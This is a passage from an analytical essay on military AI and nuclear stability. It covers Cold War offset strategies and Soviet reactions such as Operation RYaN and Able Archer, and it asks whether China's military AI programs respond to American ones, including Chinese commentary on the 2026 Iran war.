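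Russia is a difficult case for the theory because it has the world's largest nuclear arsenal and should feel confident. Horowitz attributes its interest in automation to its weak conventional forces, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it adds a second cause. Confidence is also hard to observe except through what a government builds, so one could explain almost any decision to automate by saying the government must have felt insecure.

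He adds that autocrats have their own reason to automate, because they often distrust their soldiers and machines would leave fewer people able to disobey an order or turn their weapons on the regime. Lim's account of Xi's distrust of his generals fits this pattern. How dangerous this is depends partly on whether serious accidents are unavoidable in complex systems, as some theorists believe, or whether good training can prevent most of them.

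Horowitz concedes that the evidence so far cannot support even a weak empirical conclusion about AI's effect on nuclear stability. His proposals for agreements between governments do not depend on settling that question.

### What these arguments predict

Horowitz applies his claim about retaliation to the United States, Russia, North Korea and Pakistan. The other entries in this table apply his and Scharre's reasoning to cases they did not analyze.

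| | Arms race test | Trust in machines | Confidence in retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | A race only if Congress funds the surge and China's spending also accelerates | Overconfidence while new models arrive quickly, then distrust after a serious failure | Little reason to automate nuclear decisions |
| **China** | No race while its growth stays below 10 percent | Overconfidence may last longer, because few commanders have combat experience | Less temptation as its arsenal grows, more if American AI threatens that arsenal |
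| **Russia** | Its war in Ukraine explains fast growth better than a race in AI | Combat should teach it the limits of its drones, but not of its nuclear warning systems | Moderate temptation, because of conventional weakness |
| **North Korea or Pakistan** | Too weak to race with the United States, though Pakistan could race with India | Overconfidence is likely if it has few experts and little data | The strongest temptation to automate |

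By Horowitz's reasoning, a larger arsenal should make China's leaders more willing to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but distrust of their officers should make them less willing. So far, Xi has accepted human control in principle, agreeing with President Biden in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The effect of an American lead would then depend on which capabilities it involved. Better software for defending ships near Taiwan would do little to weaken China's ability to retaliate. Software that could find China's missile launchers and submarines might persuade Chinese leaders to give machines more control over a nuclear response, even if the United States never intended to strike first and kept its own nuclear forces under human control.

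## What the Cold War offset strategies did to stability

The United States tried twice during the Cold War to offset the larger armies of the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies with better technology. It relied on nuclear weapons in the 1950s and turned to precision weapons in the 1970s. Robert Work believes that both efforts deterred a Soviet invasion of Western Europe and that the second helped end the Cold War. Critics of pursuing superiority point to the Soviet nuclear build-up that followed the first effort, and to November 1983, when a NATO exercise may have led Soviet commanders to prepare for nuclear war.

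### How the offsets got their names

Work calls these efforts the First and Second Offsets. Nobody used the term "First Offset" in the 1950s, according to *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), written at the RAND Corporation for the Pentagon's historians. A few officials in the 1970s, including Defense Secretary Harold Brown, did speak of offsetting Soviet numbers. Work and his colleagues later joined the two episodes into one story to win support for a third offset. Stephanie O'Sullivan, a former senior intelligence official, told the RAND researchers that this "myth" helped Work inspire people.

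Work traces the idea to the Second World War. He told Manea that American planners thought they needed more than 200 infantry divisions to win, but that so many soldiers would have left too few workers for the arms factories. They stopped at 90 divisions and relied on air power. The plan narrowly succeeded, but during the Battle of the Bulge in 1944 the Army ran out of infantry and rushed untrained troops to the front.

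Gentile and colleagues also raise the more serious problem that nobody knows whether American technology would have stopped a Warsaw Pact invasion, because none happened. The Third Offset therefore rested on a view of history that its supporters could not prove. Critics of the offsets have a similar difficulty, because it is hard to say how close the world came to a nuclear war that never happened. The best evidence is what Soviet leaders and officers built, planned and feared in response to the offsets.

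### The New Look and the Soviet build-up

When Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many conventional ground troops as the United States and its main allies. According to Work, Eisenhower's advisers told him that deterring an invasion would take about 90 divisions. He thought an army that size would cripple the economy, and the European allies could not or would not contribute much more. In October 1953 he approved the New Look, a strategy that kept a smaller army in Europe and threatened "massive retaliatory damage" with nuclear weapons, both on the battlefield and against the Soviet Union.

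The table gives rounded warhead counts for each country. The American figures are official, and the Soviet ones are estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, researchers who tracked nuclear arsenals.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 1,200 | 120 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1965 | 31,100 | 6,100 |
| 1970 | 26,000 | 11,600 |
| 1980 | 24,100 | 30,100 |
| 1986 | 23,300 | 40,200 |

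The first three rows look like the spiral that critics describe, in which the United States built quickly and the Soviet Union followed. The later rows fit that pattern less well. The American stockpile peaked in 1967 and had shrunk by a quarter by 1986, yet the Soviet stockpile grew more than sixfold between 1965 and 1986. If Soviet planners had been reacting only to the size of the American stockpile, they would have slowed down.

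The Soviets may have been reacting to the quality of American missiles, which were becoming more accurate and carrying several warheads each. They also wanted to avoid another humiliation like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But some of the pressure came from inside the Soviet system. CIA analysts described a Soviet planning style of "never having enough", which Americans called worst-case planning and the Soviets considered realism. Soviet planners could also overrate American weapons. According to IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, American troops found in exercises that two of their small atomic weapons were almost useless, while the Soviets became convinced that the same weapons were highly effective.

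Nuclear superiority also tempted the side that had it to strike first. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen outlined how a small surprise attack might destroy the Soviet nuclear forces, which American intelligence knew were few and poorly prepared. President Kennedy did not order an attack, but he could not have seriously considered one if the two arsenals had been equally secure.

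The American advantage became less useful once the Soviet Union had weapons that could survive an attack. As Gentile and colleagues explain, a threat to start a nuclear war over minor aggression was no longer believable. The Army had reorganized its divisions to fight on a nuclear battlefield but gave up the new structure by the early 1960s. Kennedy replaced the New Look with Flexible Response, which gave him military options short of nuclear war. Those options also allowed the United States to enter the Vietnam War in small steps.

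Work thinks the New Look succeeded because it made the Soviets change their plans for invading Western Europe. They now planned to attack with conventional weapons in successive waves, called echelons. After breaking through at one point, they would send an armored force deep behind NATO's lines before NATO governments could agree to use nuclear weapons. This shows that Soviet planners took the nuclear threat seriously. It is weaker evidence that the threat made Europe stable, because an army that has to act before its enemy can decide gains by attacking suddenly. Work also told Manea that the Soviets reacted to the First Offset by seeking nuclear parity and conventional superiority. By the mid-1970s, many American officials believed the Soviets had achieved both.

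### How Assault Breaker worked on paper

The October 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbors showed American officers what a large tank war in Europe might be like. Losses in armored units reached 50 percent. The two sides lost more armor and artillery than the U.S. Army had in Europe, according to War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy*. Some Americans feared that NATO would use up its conventional weapons so quickly that it would have to turn to nuclear ones even earlier than planned.

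Planners in a Pentagon research program believed that very accurate conventional weapons could do enough damage to replace nuclear weapons in most cases. In the late 1970s William Perry asked DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to test this idea against the second wave of a Soviet attack. NATO's front-line troops might hold the first wave, but the Soviets were counting on fresh divisions to advance through any gap it opened. If those divisions never reached the front, the breakthrough would fail.

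DARPA's project, Assault Breaker, connected sensors, command links and missiles in four steps:

1. An aircraft behind NATO's lines scanned the ground with a radar that could pick out moving vehicles far beyond the front. It could see columns forming up and follow them along the roads.
2. A data link sent the radar picture to a command center on the ground, where the staff turned it into target locations and chose which column to attack.
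3. A missile battery fired at the place where the column would be when the missile arrived. The radar kept following the column, and the missile received corrections in flight.
4. Above the column, the missile released many smaller weapons. Each one looked for a vehicle with its own sensor and struck it from above, where a tank's armor is thin.

All of this had to happen quickly, because a column moving at 20 kilometers an hour covers 10 kilometers in half an hour, and a target location soon becomes useless. Work compared Assault Breaker with Britain's 1940 air defense network. British radar showed where the German bombers were going, but fighters still had to get close and fire unguided rounds. A missile as accurate at long range as at short range let an army do much more with the same kind of information.

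Under the Army's 1982 AirLand Battle doctrine, corps commanders would attack enemy forces three days from the front, division commanders would attack those one day away, and battalions would fight the enemy in front of them. Gentile and colleagues note that the doctrine relied on proven technology rather than future inventions. The United States was also developing stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar and could therefore strike targets behind Soviet air defenses.

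Destroying an army on its way to invade is a defensive act, but NATO could have used the same radar and missiles to hit airfields and headquarters in an attack of its own. In Jervis's scheme, this makes offense and defense hard to distinguish, and some Soviet officers did have trouble telling them apart. Colonel L. V. Levadov wrote in a confidential Soviet article in 1984 that NATO had practiced deep strikes in its exercises the previous year, and that it was hard to distinguish the training from "actual preparation of large-scale aggression" (excerpted in National Security Archive, 2025).

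### Ogarkov's warning

In 1979, before DARPA had shown that Assault Breaker worked, the Soviets held a war game to find out what would happen if NATO deployed it. The game suggested that NATO could break up an invasion without using nuclear weapons. According to Work, DARPA's successful demonstration in 1982 and 1983 convinced the Soviets that the result was accurate.

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, publicly warned in a 1984 article that new technology could make conventional weapons at least ten times as destructive and bring them closer to "weapons of mass destruction in terms of effectiveness" (translation printed in DefenceTalk's *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*). Soviet theorists called the combination of sensors, command systems and precision weapons a "reconnaissance-strike complex". They concluded that it marked a revolution in warfare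 years before most American strategists did.

Robert Work concludes that the Second Offset persuaded the Soviet General Staff that a conventional invasion would probably fail. This is the strongest evidence from the Cold War that a technological lead can deter an attack. Soviet officers could see the American program, believed it would work, and became less confident about attacking.

The evidence has weaknesses, though. Much of this account comes from Work, who was using it to argue for another offset. Ogarkov had an incentive to emphasize American progress because he wanted the Soviet Union to spend more on electronics and precision weapons. He lost his post in September 1984, probably in part because of disputes over military spending. No one can show that Soviet leaders would have invaded if they had been more confident of winning.

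Precision weapons may also have reduced both sides' reliance on nuclear ones. IDA found that by 1982 the large exercises of both NATO and the Warsaw Pact dealt almost entirely with conventional war. However, the Soviet military seems to have begun preparing for a purely conventional war around 1977, well before DARPA demonstrated Assault Breaker, so that program cannot have been the only reason for the shift. Both alliances continued to rehearse nuclear war in less visible exercises such as Able Archer.

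### Operation RYaN

The Soviets were more frightened by American nuclear plans than by Assault Breaker. The United States was developing two missiles, the land-based MX and the submarine-launched Trident D-5, accurate enough to threaten Soviet missile silos and command bunkers. It also planned to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany, about ten minutes' flight from the western Soviet Union. In March 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system to shoot down missiles in flight. The historian Simon Miles describes in *The War Scare That Wasn't* how Warsaw Pact leaders imagined that accurate American missiles would destroy most of the Soviet arsenal and the missile defense would stop the rest.

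Even so, Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union from November 1982 to February 1984, did not think the Americans wanted war. In 1981, when he ran the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, he told the East German security minister that the Americans were seeking superiority to "declare checkmate against us without starting a war". A leader who fears this has reason to build more weapons but little reason to strike first.

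Through Operation RYaN, named after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack", the KGB nevertheless looked for signs that the West was about to strike. These included unusually full parking lots at government buildings, large blood drives, the transfer of archives to protected sites and the mass slaughter of livestock. A computer model weighed 40,000 military, political and economic factors. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015), in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, report that the model put Soviet power in 1984 at 45 percent of American power.

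Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, said that KGB stations had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. Such reports could have made Moscow more anxious and led it to demand more of them. But Miles found that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. The KGB did not send instructions to some foreign stations until that February and did not settle the final list of 292 signs until 1986. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, thought RYaN a "burdensome waste of time". The operation is evidence that Soviet leaders worried about a surprise attack, but not that they expected one in 1983.

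### The dispute over Able Archer

In Able Archer 83, an exercise held from November 7 to 11, 1983, NATO headquarters staff rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In the script, the Warsaw Pact had invaded West Germany with chemical weapons. NATO responded with a few nuclear strikes and, when those failed to stop the advance, with an all-out attack. Real tensions were also high after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard on September 1 and the United States invaded Grenada in late October.

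NATO held the exercise every year, but the 1983 version had new features. Messages sent beforehand simulated moving forces from normal readiness through several stages of alert. Some aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. In a related exercise, the United States had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the White House on intelligence, reviewed the episode in 1990 using hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews. Jones and colleagues report that the board found the Soviets had flown more than 36 intelligence missions during the exercise and moved nuclear weapons from storage to combat units by helicopter. They had also grounded all their other military aircraft from November 4 to 10, probably to keep as many as possible ready for combat.

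The board concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It believed that at least some Soviet forces had been preparing to preempt or retaliate against a NATO attack. It criticized American intelligence agencies for assuming that Soviet leaders knew the United States would not start a war. Senator Connally and Secretary Acheson had made a similar assumption in 1949.

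Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the U.S. Air Forces in Europe, had noticed the Soviet activity but decided not to raise the American alert level to match. The board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". In a memorandum written when he retired in 1989, Perroots reported that a Soviet air army had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He asked what would have happened if the Americans had raised their own alert. The State Department published the memorandum in 2021 and later removed it from its official history without notice, according to the National Security Archive.

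Miles argues that the story that Able Archer nearly led to war depends mostly on Gordievsky, and that records from the former Warsaw Pact contradict it. The East German military knew the exercise's script in advance and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. The Czechoslovak intelligence report on the exercise was just over a page long. Soviet officers were monitoring the communications that NATO would use to release its nuclear weapons, and believed they would recognize a real order.

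The Soviet leadership did not behave as if war were near. According to Miles, the Warsaw Pact ended its alert on November 9, just as the exercise reached the nuclear stage that could have disguised a real attack. A preemptive strike would have needed the approval of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. When the Politburo met on November 15, it discussed only domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, later said that Able Archer had never come to the Politburo's attention.

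Miles is convincing about the leaders in Moscow, but his evidence is weaker on air units in East Germany and Poland. Most of the Soviet military and KGB files that could settle the question are still closed. His date for the end of the alert is also hard to reconcile with the board's finding that Soviet aircraft stayed on the ground through November 10. The board had American intelligence reports that are still secret, but it wrote before historians could use the Eastern archives.

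Both accounts may be partly right. The Politburo could have been calm while commanders closer to NATO took precautions. The main danger would then have been an American alert in response, which those commanders might have taken as confirmation of an attack.

Miles and the board agree that the Soviets feared American superiority. The board thought key Soviet leaders expected that superiority to lead to a surprise attack. Miles found that Warsaw Pact defense ministers spent their 1983 meeting talking about how the West was pulling ahead, but never discussed the possibility that NATO would strike first. The meeting is better evidence that the Soviets felt pressure to arm than that they felt pressure to strike first.

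The Pershing II might have changed that. A CIA analysis released by the National Security Archive found that the missile gave the Soviets "an additional incentive" to strike first if they believed NATO was about to use nuclear weapons. Able Archer did not test this, because the West German parliament had not yet voted to accept the missiles.

The episode may also have made Reagan more careful. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them it had no such intention. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, remembered him as more skeptical and said he suspected the Soviets might be faking their fear.

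### Doubts about retaliation

The political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green think the Soviets had good reason to doubt that they could retaliate after an American first strike. They concluded that the United States had become good at tracking submarines and mobile missiles, during the Cold War and after it, though most analysts had assumed these weapons were very hard to find. In *The MAD Who Wasn't There*, they used Soviet sources to argue that Soviet leaders were not confident that mutual assured destruction, or MAD, would last.

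*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) describes how this competition worked. In the 1960s the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines and kept its ability to do so secret. When a spy ring revealed it, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover part of that ability. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence, the United States also developed a program called Canopy Wing to disrupt Soviet command systems, including those that controlled nuclear weapons. The Soviets may have fixed the weaknesses in their nuclear forces a few years later.

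These findings challenge the view, associated with Jervis and Waltz among others, that competition becomes pointless once both sides have large nuclear forces. If that were true, the two countries should have stopped racing in the 1970s, but they did not. Green argues in *The Revolution that Failed* that the nuclear balance was delicate enough to make competition rational, an account that H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11* describes as revisionist. In a *Book Review Roundtable* on his work, Scott Sagan would give more weight to bureaucracies as causes, and Jayita Sarkar to the defense industry. If they are right, both countries might have kept building weapons even if their leaders had felt secure.

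The semi-automatic launch system Perimeter is further evidence of Soviet doubts. The Soviets began developing it in 1974 and put it into service in 1985. Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on it, said leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If an attack then cut off the General Staff, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch the rockets that broadcast the order to retaliate. By most accounts, Soviet planners considered a version without the crew but rejected it.

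Yarynich thought Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely. Leaders who received an uncertain warning could wait, because the Soviet Union would be able to retaliate even if they were killed. On this view, the system improved crisis stability, though it added ways for machines to fail. But it could not discourage the Americans from attacking the Soviet leadership, because the Soviets kept it secret. Work on Perimeter began before Assault Breaker and Reagan, so it was not a response to either.

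### The offsets and the end of the Cold War

No war came, the Soviet Union failed to match American technology, and it then agreed to large cuts in its forces. Supporters of the offsets can point to these outcomes, but the offsets were only one of several causes.

Any major war in Europe could have become nuclear, which was a strong reason to avoid one with or without precision weapons. The United States never fielded Assault Breaker as a complete system, and the radar aircraft and missile that grew out of it first saw combat against Iraq in 1991. Any effect they had on the Soviet Union therefore came from what Soviet officers expected them to do. The victory over Iraq was an imperfect test, because later research, as Gentile and colleagues note, attributed it partly to the Iraqi army's weakness and the coalition's unity, leadership and supply system.

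The Soviets fell behind in technology. By 1988 the CIA had found no Soviet system for detecting stealth aircraft, although the Americans had let the Soviets learn that such aircraft existed. Leese adds that academic and commercial exchanges in the 1970s gave the Soviets access to Western computing. They still could not keep up, which suggests that the weakness lay in their own economy and that the Second Offset exploited this weakness more than it caused it.

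Some Americans hoped to make the weakness worse. In 1972 the strategist Andrew Marshall proposed to "induce Soviet costs to rise" by forcing the Soviet Union to keep up with new weapons. Evidence that this happened is mixed. The advisory board reported that Soviet purchases of military equipment rose by 5 to 10 percent in 1983, but the CIA estimated at the time that total military spending had grown only about 2 percent a year since the mid-1970s. Military spending was already a heavy burden on the Soviet economy before Reagan took office.

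American military spending is not a clean measure of the offset either, because it also paid for nuclear missiles, ships and salaries. It rose by more than 40 percent after inflation between 1980 and 1986. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn’t*, describes this build-up as largely a reaction to the Soviet missile program of the 1970s, which had made Americans feel vulnerable, and judges that the danger was not real. Overestimates of the Soviet threat thus also contributed to the American side of the arms race.

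The arms treaties partly support the idea that strength produces agreement. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy 2,692 land-based missiles, including every Pershing II. The Soviets might not have given up their missiles if NATO had offered nothing in return. But they had left the negotiations in November 1983, when the American deployment began, and they accepted the treaty only after Gorbachev came to power in 1985.

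The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, which removed the Soviet numerical advantage that both offsets had tried to cancel. By then, however, Gorbachev had announced that he would withdraw or disband units with 10,000 tanks, and the communist governments of Eastern Europe had fallen.

The United States negotiated from a stronger position than the Soviet Union at the end of the Cold War. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the United States used the idea of strategic stability to tip the nuclear balance in its favor during the talks that led to the 1991 START treaty. The result was a victory for the American view of stability rather than a compromise. A state can therefore pursue arms control and superiority together, at least when the weaker side badly wants an agreement.

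Andropov and Gorbachev responded differently to the American lead. Andropov saw it as an attempt to force the Soviet Union to give in, and his intelligence services watched for an attack. Gorbachev faced a wider technological gap but decided that the West would not invade and that the economy needed the money he was spending on the military. The gap may have helped him persuade his generals to accept fewer tanks, since Ogarkov had already warned them how destructive the new conventional weapons would be.

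## Are Chinese military AI programs a response to American ones

Historians can use war games, memoirs and opened archives to study how the Soviet Union reacted to American technology. China's military archives are closed, so most of the evidence about its reaction to American AI comes from published articles by Chinese officers, engineers and scholars.

If American military AI caused the Chinese programs, we would expect the Chinese efforts to start or speed up soon after the American ones, and Chinese officials to cite the American programs as their reason. We would also expect China to buy equipment that makes little sense except as a reply, such as devices for confusing a particular American targeting system. Any one of these signs can mislead. Two countries may start at the same time because the same technology became available to both, and an engineer who wants funding has a reason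 to say that a rival is ahead.

It also matters whether Chinese planners are worried about American aircraft carriers and guided missiles, about AI that American companies build for civilian use, or about the Pentagon's own AI programs. The carriers, missiles, and civilian AI would remain even if the Pentagon scaled back its AI plans.

### The Third Offset

Robert Work's Third Offset is a good test case because it began on a known date and AI was close to its center. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced it in November 2014, and Work led it until he left the Pentagon in mid-2017. Gentile and colleagues trace it to a worry that, while the United States was fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq, China and Russia had built long-range missiles and air defenses that would make it much harder for American forces to reach a war in Asia or Europe. Gentile and colleagues present this as the view of American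 defense planners and say they did not check whether intelligence agencies agreed.

The first two offsets had made up for smaller armies. Work instead needed to get American forces past the missiles, and he hoped to do it with AI, machine learning, uncrewed vehicles and cyber weapons. Gentile and colleagues describe the aim as creating "an overmatch" of Chinese and Russian capabilities. Some of Work's colleagues, and at times Work himself, did not mind which technologies the Pentagon chose as long as each served a new way of fighting. Work also wanted the United States to treat China as a competitor instead of a possible partner, which was still a "somewhat heretical" idea in the Pentagon in 2014.

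When Gentile and colleagues finished their research in 2020, they thought it was too early to say whether the Third Offset had cancelled any Chinese or Russian advantage. But they counted it a success because the Pentagon adopted many of its ideas in the 2018 National Defense Strategy and began to work more closely with Silicon Valley. On this account, Work changed the Pentagon's thinking more than its weapons, so Chinese observers before 2018 were reacting mainly to what the Americans said they would build.

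### What Chinese specialists wrote

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* looks for a reaction to the United States in Chinese academic journals. It covers all 140 articles in China's largest academic database with the Chinese words for both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. The articles were published between 1988 and 2022 and contain more than 800,000 characters. Most of the writers worked for military institutes, universities or companies. The study combines a reading of every article with word counts done by software.

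In the earliest article, from 1988, Qian Xiaojiang described American progress in software that helps managers make decisions and urged China to have "some sense of urgency" about studying it. Almost nobody else wrote about the subject until 2015. The number of articles then grew rapidly, but never exceeded about 25 a year.

Ninety of the 140 articles, or 64 percent, mention the United States. It appears more often than all other countries combined, although the writers also examined Russia, Japan, Israel and several European countries. Many of the writers saw the Third Offset as an attempt to preserve or extend an American lead. Wang Li, who worked for the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that the United States wanted to "widen the gap with potential opponents" and that China urgently needed to catch up.

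The study concludes that American success in AI became a main source of anxiety for Chinese strategists and sped up Chinese plans. The Chinese writers mostly wanted to close the gap with the United States rather than overtake it. A few advised against haste. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the Chinese military.

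This looks like the spiral model, in which one side's effort to stay ahead frightens the other into arming, but the study has no comparison group. If 60 percent of Chinese articles about submarines or military logistics also mention the United States, then 64 percent would show only that Chinese military writers usually compare their country with the strongest one. The figure would be much stronger evidence for the spiral model if the usual share were 20 percent.

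The rise in articles also partly reflects a change in vocabulary. In October 2017 Xi Jinping called on the military to speed up "intelligentization", which gave writers a reason to put the word "intelligent" in their titles. A few years earlier, an engineer might have described an "intelligent" drone as "unmanned" instead, and the search would have missed the article. Chinese AI research was also under way long before 2015, although the search found very few articles from that period. Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, notes in an essay for the Hoover Institution that a state research program called the 863 Plan was supporting early AI research from the late 1980s.

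The study acknowledges that the articles are not official policy and that it could not include secret documents. The articles come mostly from people who work on military AI, believe in it, and benefit when their superiors worry about falling behind. Marshal Ogarkov had a similar incentive when he warned about American precision weapons in 1984.

### The AlphaGo explanation

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, defeated the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. The match shocked the Chinese public and military. Of the 140 articles, the most cited and downloaded one explains how AlphaGo worked and what a military could do with similar methods.

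One of its authors, Hu Xiaofeng of the Chinese military's National Defense University, wrote elsewhere that year about AlphaGo and Deep Green, an American military project to help commanders plan. He thought that an army short of modern vehicles could catch up by buying them, but an army that fell behind in AI might never catch up, because a war might not leave it time.

Kania found that more senior bodies had also noticed AlphaGo's match. In August 2016 the Joint Staff Department, which plans Chinese military operations, published a commentary that treated AlphaGo's victory as proof of what AI could do for command and war-gaming. The commentary carries more official weight than an academic journal article.

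Google DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by an American company, built AlphaGo to play Go. If AlphaGo was what persuaded Chinese leaders to invest in military AI, they would have invested even if the Pentagon had never announced the Third Offset. That announcement and AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol were only 16 months apart, so yearly counts of articles cannot separate their effects. The match cannot explain any growth in 2015, because it had not yet happened, but a small rise is weak evidence when there are so few articles a year.

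American civilian policy also seems to have influenced China's AI plans. In October 2016 the White House published two reports on AI, and many Chinese strategists took them as a sign that the United States was about to make AI a national priority. The following July the Chinese government issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, which resembled the American reports in its goals and details. The resemblance is good evidence of American influence but not of fear, since governments also copy ideas they admire. The study suggests that China might copy American caution too, such as rules that keep people in control of nuclear weapons.

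### A reaction to an effort already under way

Kania writes that the Third Offset "intensified" a Chinese effort to modernize, which implies that the effort had already begun. In August 2014, more than two months before Hagel's announcement, Xi called for the armed forces to keep up with global trends and promote military innovation. He was speaking about innovation in general, so the speech does not show that AI was already a priority. Xi made AI a priority in October 2017, after Chinese leaders had seen the Third Offset, AlphaGo and the White House reports and had adopted a national plan of their own, so the timing is consistent with almost any explanation of his decision.

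In *Chinese Perceptions of the “Third Offset Strategy”*, Wood (2016) reported that Chinese officers and academics were watching the American program closely, though not all of them found it frightening. Wang Peng and Shao Dan, who taught at air force academies, noted that it would need a large budget and that the Americans would struggle to keep an edge because technology spreads so easily. Ye Jianjun, a professor at a military academy, called the program "Cold War thinking".

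Wood also pointed out that China was still acquiring the technologies of the Second Offset, including stealth aircraft and its own satellite navigation system. The Chinese military therefore had reasons to buy better sensors and guided weapons regardless of what Work announced. The Jamestown Foundation's *China & the Third Offset*, which introduces a collection that includes Wood's article, states flatly that China and Russia began research programs to respond to the American one. Wood was more cautious. He thought Chinese policymakers were reacting, but wanted a fuller study of authoritative Chinese texts.

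In *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy*, Fan Gaoyue reports that Chinese defense analysts disagreed widely about American intentions. Some thought the strategy was a trap to draw China and Russia into an arms race, others thought it was a hoax to cover American weaknesses, and a third group took it as a genuine attempt to compete. The suspicion of a trap had some basis, since Andrew Marshall had proposed in 1972 to make the Soviets spend more by forcing them to keep up.

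These beliefs imply different policies. An official who suspects a trap should avoid matching American purchases and look for cheap countermeasures. One who suspects a hoax has little reason to respond, while one who takes the strategy at face value may want similar weapons. The same American announcement could therefore have produced a large Chinese response, a small one or none, depending on whose reading Chinese leaders accepted.

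China's purchases suggest that it has been more interested in countering American forces than in copying them. Wood's examples include anti-ship ballistic missiles. Kania describes Chinese companies testing increasingly large drone swarms, with up to 200 fixed-wing aircraft by May 2018, and an exhibit in China's military museum that shows a swarm attacking an aircraft carrier. The United States has by far the largest carrier fleet, so the target is evidently American. But American carriers have worried China since at least the Taiwan crisis of 1996, so the swarm is a response to the carriers rather than to American AI.

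Chinese work on what Kania calls "cognitive electronic warfare", which uses machine learning to help adapt jamming to the enemy's signals, is a better candidate for a response to American AI. She found that Chinese interest came partly from concern about American work in this field. But militaries have long competed at radio jamming, and one that expected to face any modern opponent would want to be good at it.

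### Chinese reactions to the Iran war

Chinese academics follow the Pentagon's newer AI programs too. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) discusses agreements that eight American companies made with the Department of War to put advanced AI on its classified networks. The American campaign against Iran gave Chinese military writers something more concrete to study than agreements and memoranda.

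The United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Afterward, Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist who advises the Chinese government, warned that China risked "repeating historical mistakes" if it used AI mainly for entertainment and civilian purposes (The Defense Post, *China Adviser Warns AI Gap With US After Khamenei Killing*).

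*Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* (Liu, 2026) describes an April 23 commentary in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's official newspaper. According to the commentary, the United States had used AI at every stage of a military operation for the first time, from analyzing intelligence to assessing the damage. The commentary called this a "turning point" and urged the Chinese military to adopt AI faster. Of the published Chinese statements, this comes closest to giving American military AI as a reason for Chinese investment.

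Tye Graham, a retired American Army officer, read a wider set of Chinese military writings for Breaking Defense's *What China’s PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026). He concluded that the war had mostly strengthened ideas the writers already held. For example, researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology cited Maven to argue for AI throughout the process of finding and striking targets, but researchers at the Rocket Force's engineering university had described a similar system before the war. Graham found no proof that the military had changed its doctrine or purchases.

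Some of the writers were less impressed by the software than the *PLA Daily* commentators were. Kuang Lasheng, a researcher at the Academy of Military Science, thought American AI worked in Iran because spies and sensors had spent years collecting the information it needed. He warned that even a powerful algorithm is of little use with outdated data.

Chinese analysts also learned from the Iranian side. Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei, also at the academy, were interested in how Iran's cheap drones used up far more expensive interceptors. RSIS's *150 Days of Iran War* (2026) reports that Chinese analysts thought the war had exposed weaknesses in American forces and alliances, and that Beijing may now feel more confident taking a firm stance. So an American display of military AI can alarm some Chinese observers without making the United States look unbeatable to others.

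Some of these writings treat data centers as military targets, an idea that would make much less sense without American military AI. In May 2026 a think tank affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security argued that commercial cloud and data centers were becoming physical targets because militaries increasingly depend on them to find and strike things. A month earlier, two scholars at the National Defense University had listed data centers alongside airfields and ports. If China buys weapons or writes war plans for attacking data centers, that will be stronger evidence that it is reacting to American programs than articles about catching up are.

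### Older wars, Taiwan and industrial policy

Much of China's military modernization began before either country had a military AI strategy. *Chinese Lessons from the US-Israel-Iran War in 2026* (Kumar, 2026) traces it to two American wars against Iraq. The first, in 1991, showed Chinese leaders that their copies of Soviet weapons were obsolete. The second, in 2003, led them toward the joint commands they created in 2015 and 2016. Since Chinese theorists treat AI as the next stage after computer networks and precision weapons, the AI programs partly continue these reforms.

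This explanation still leaves the United States partly responsible, because the reforms were a response to American power. But it limits what American restraint could achieve, since canceling a Pentagon AI program would not change what Chinese officers learned from the 1991 Gulf War.

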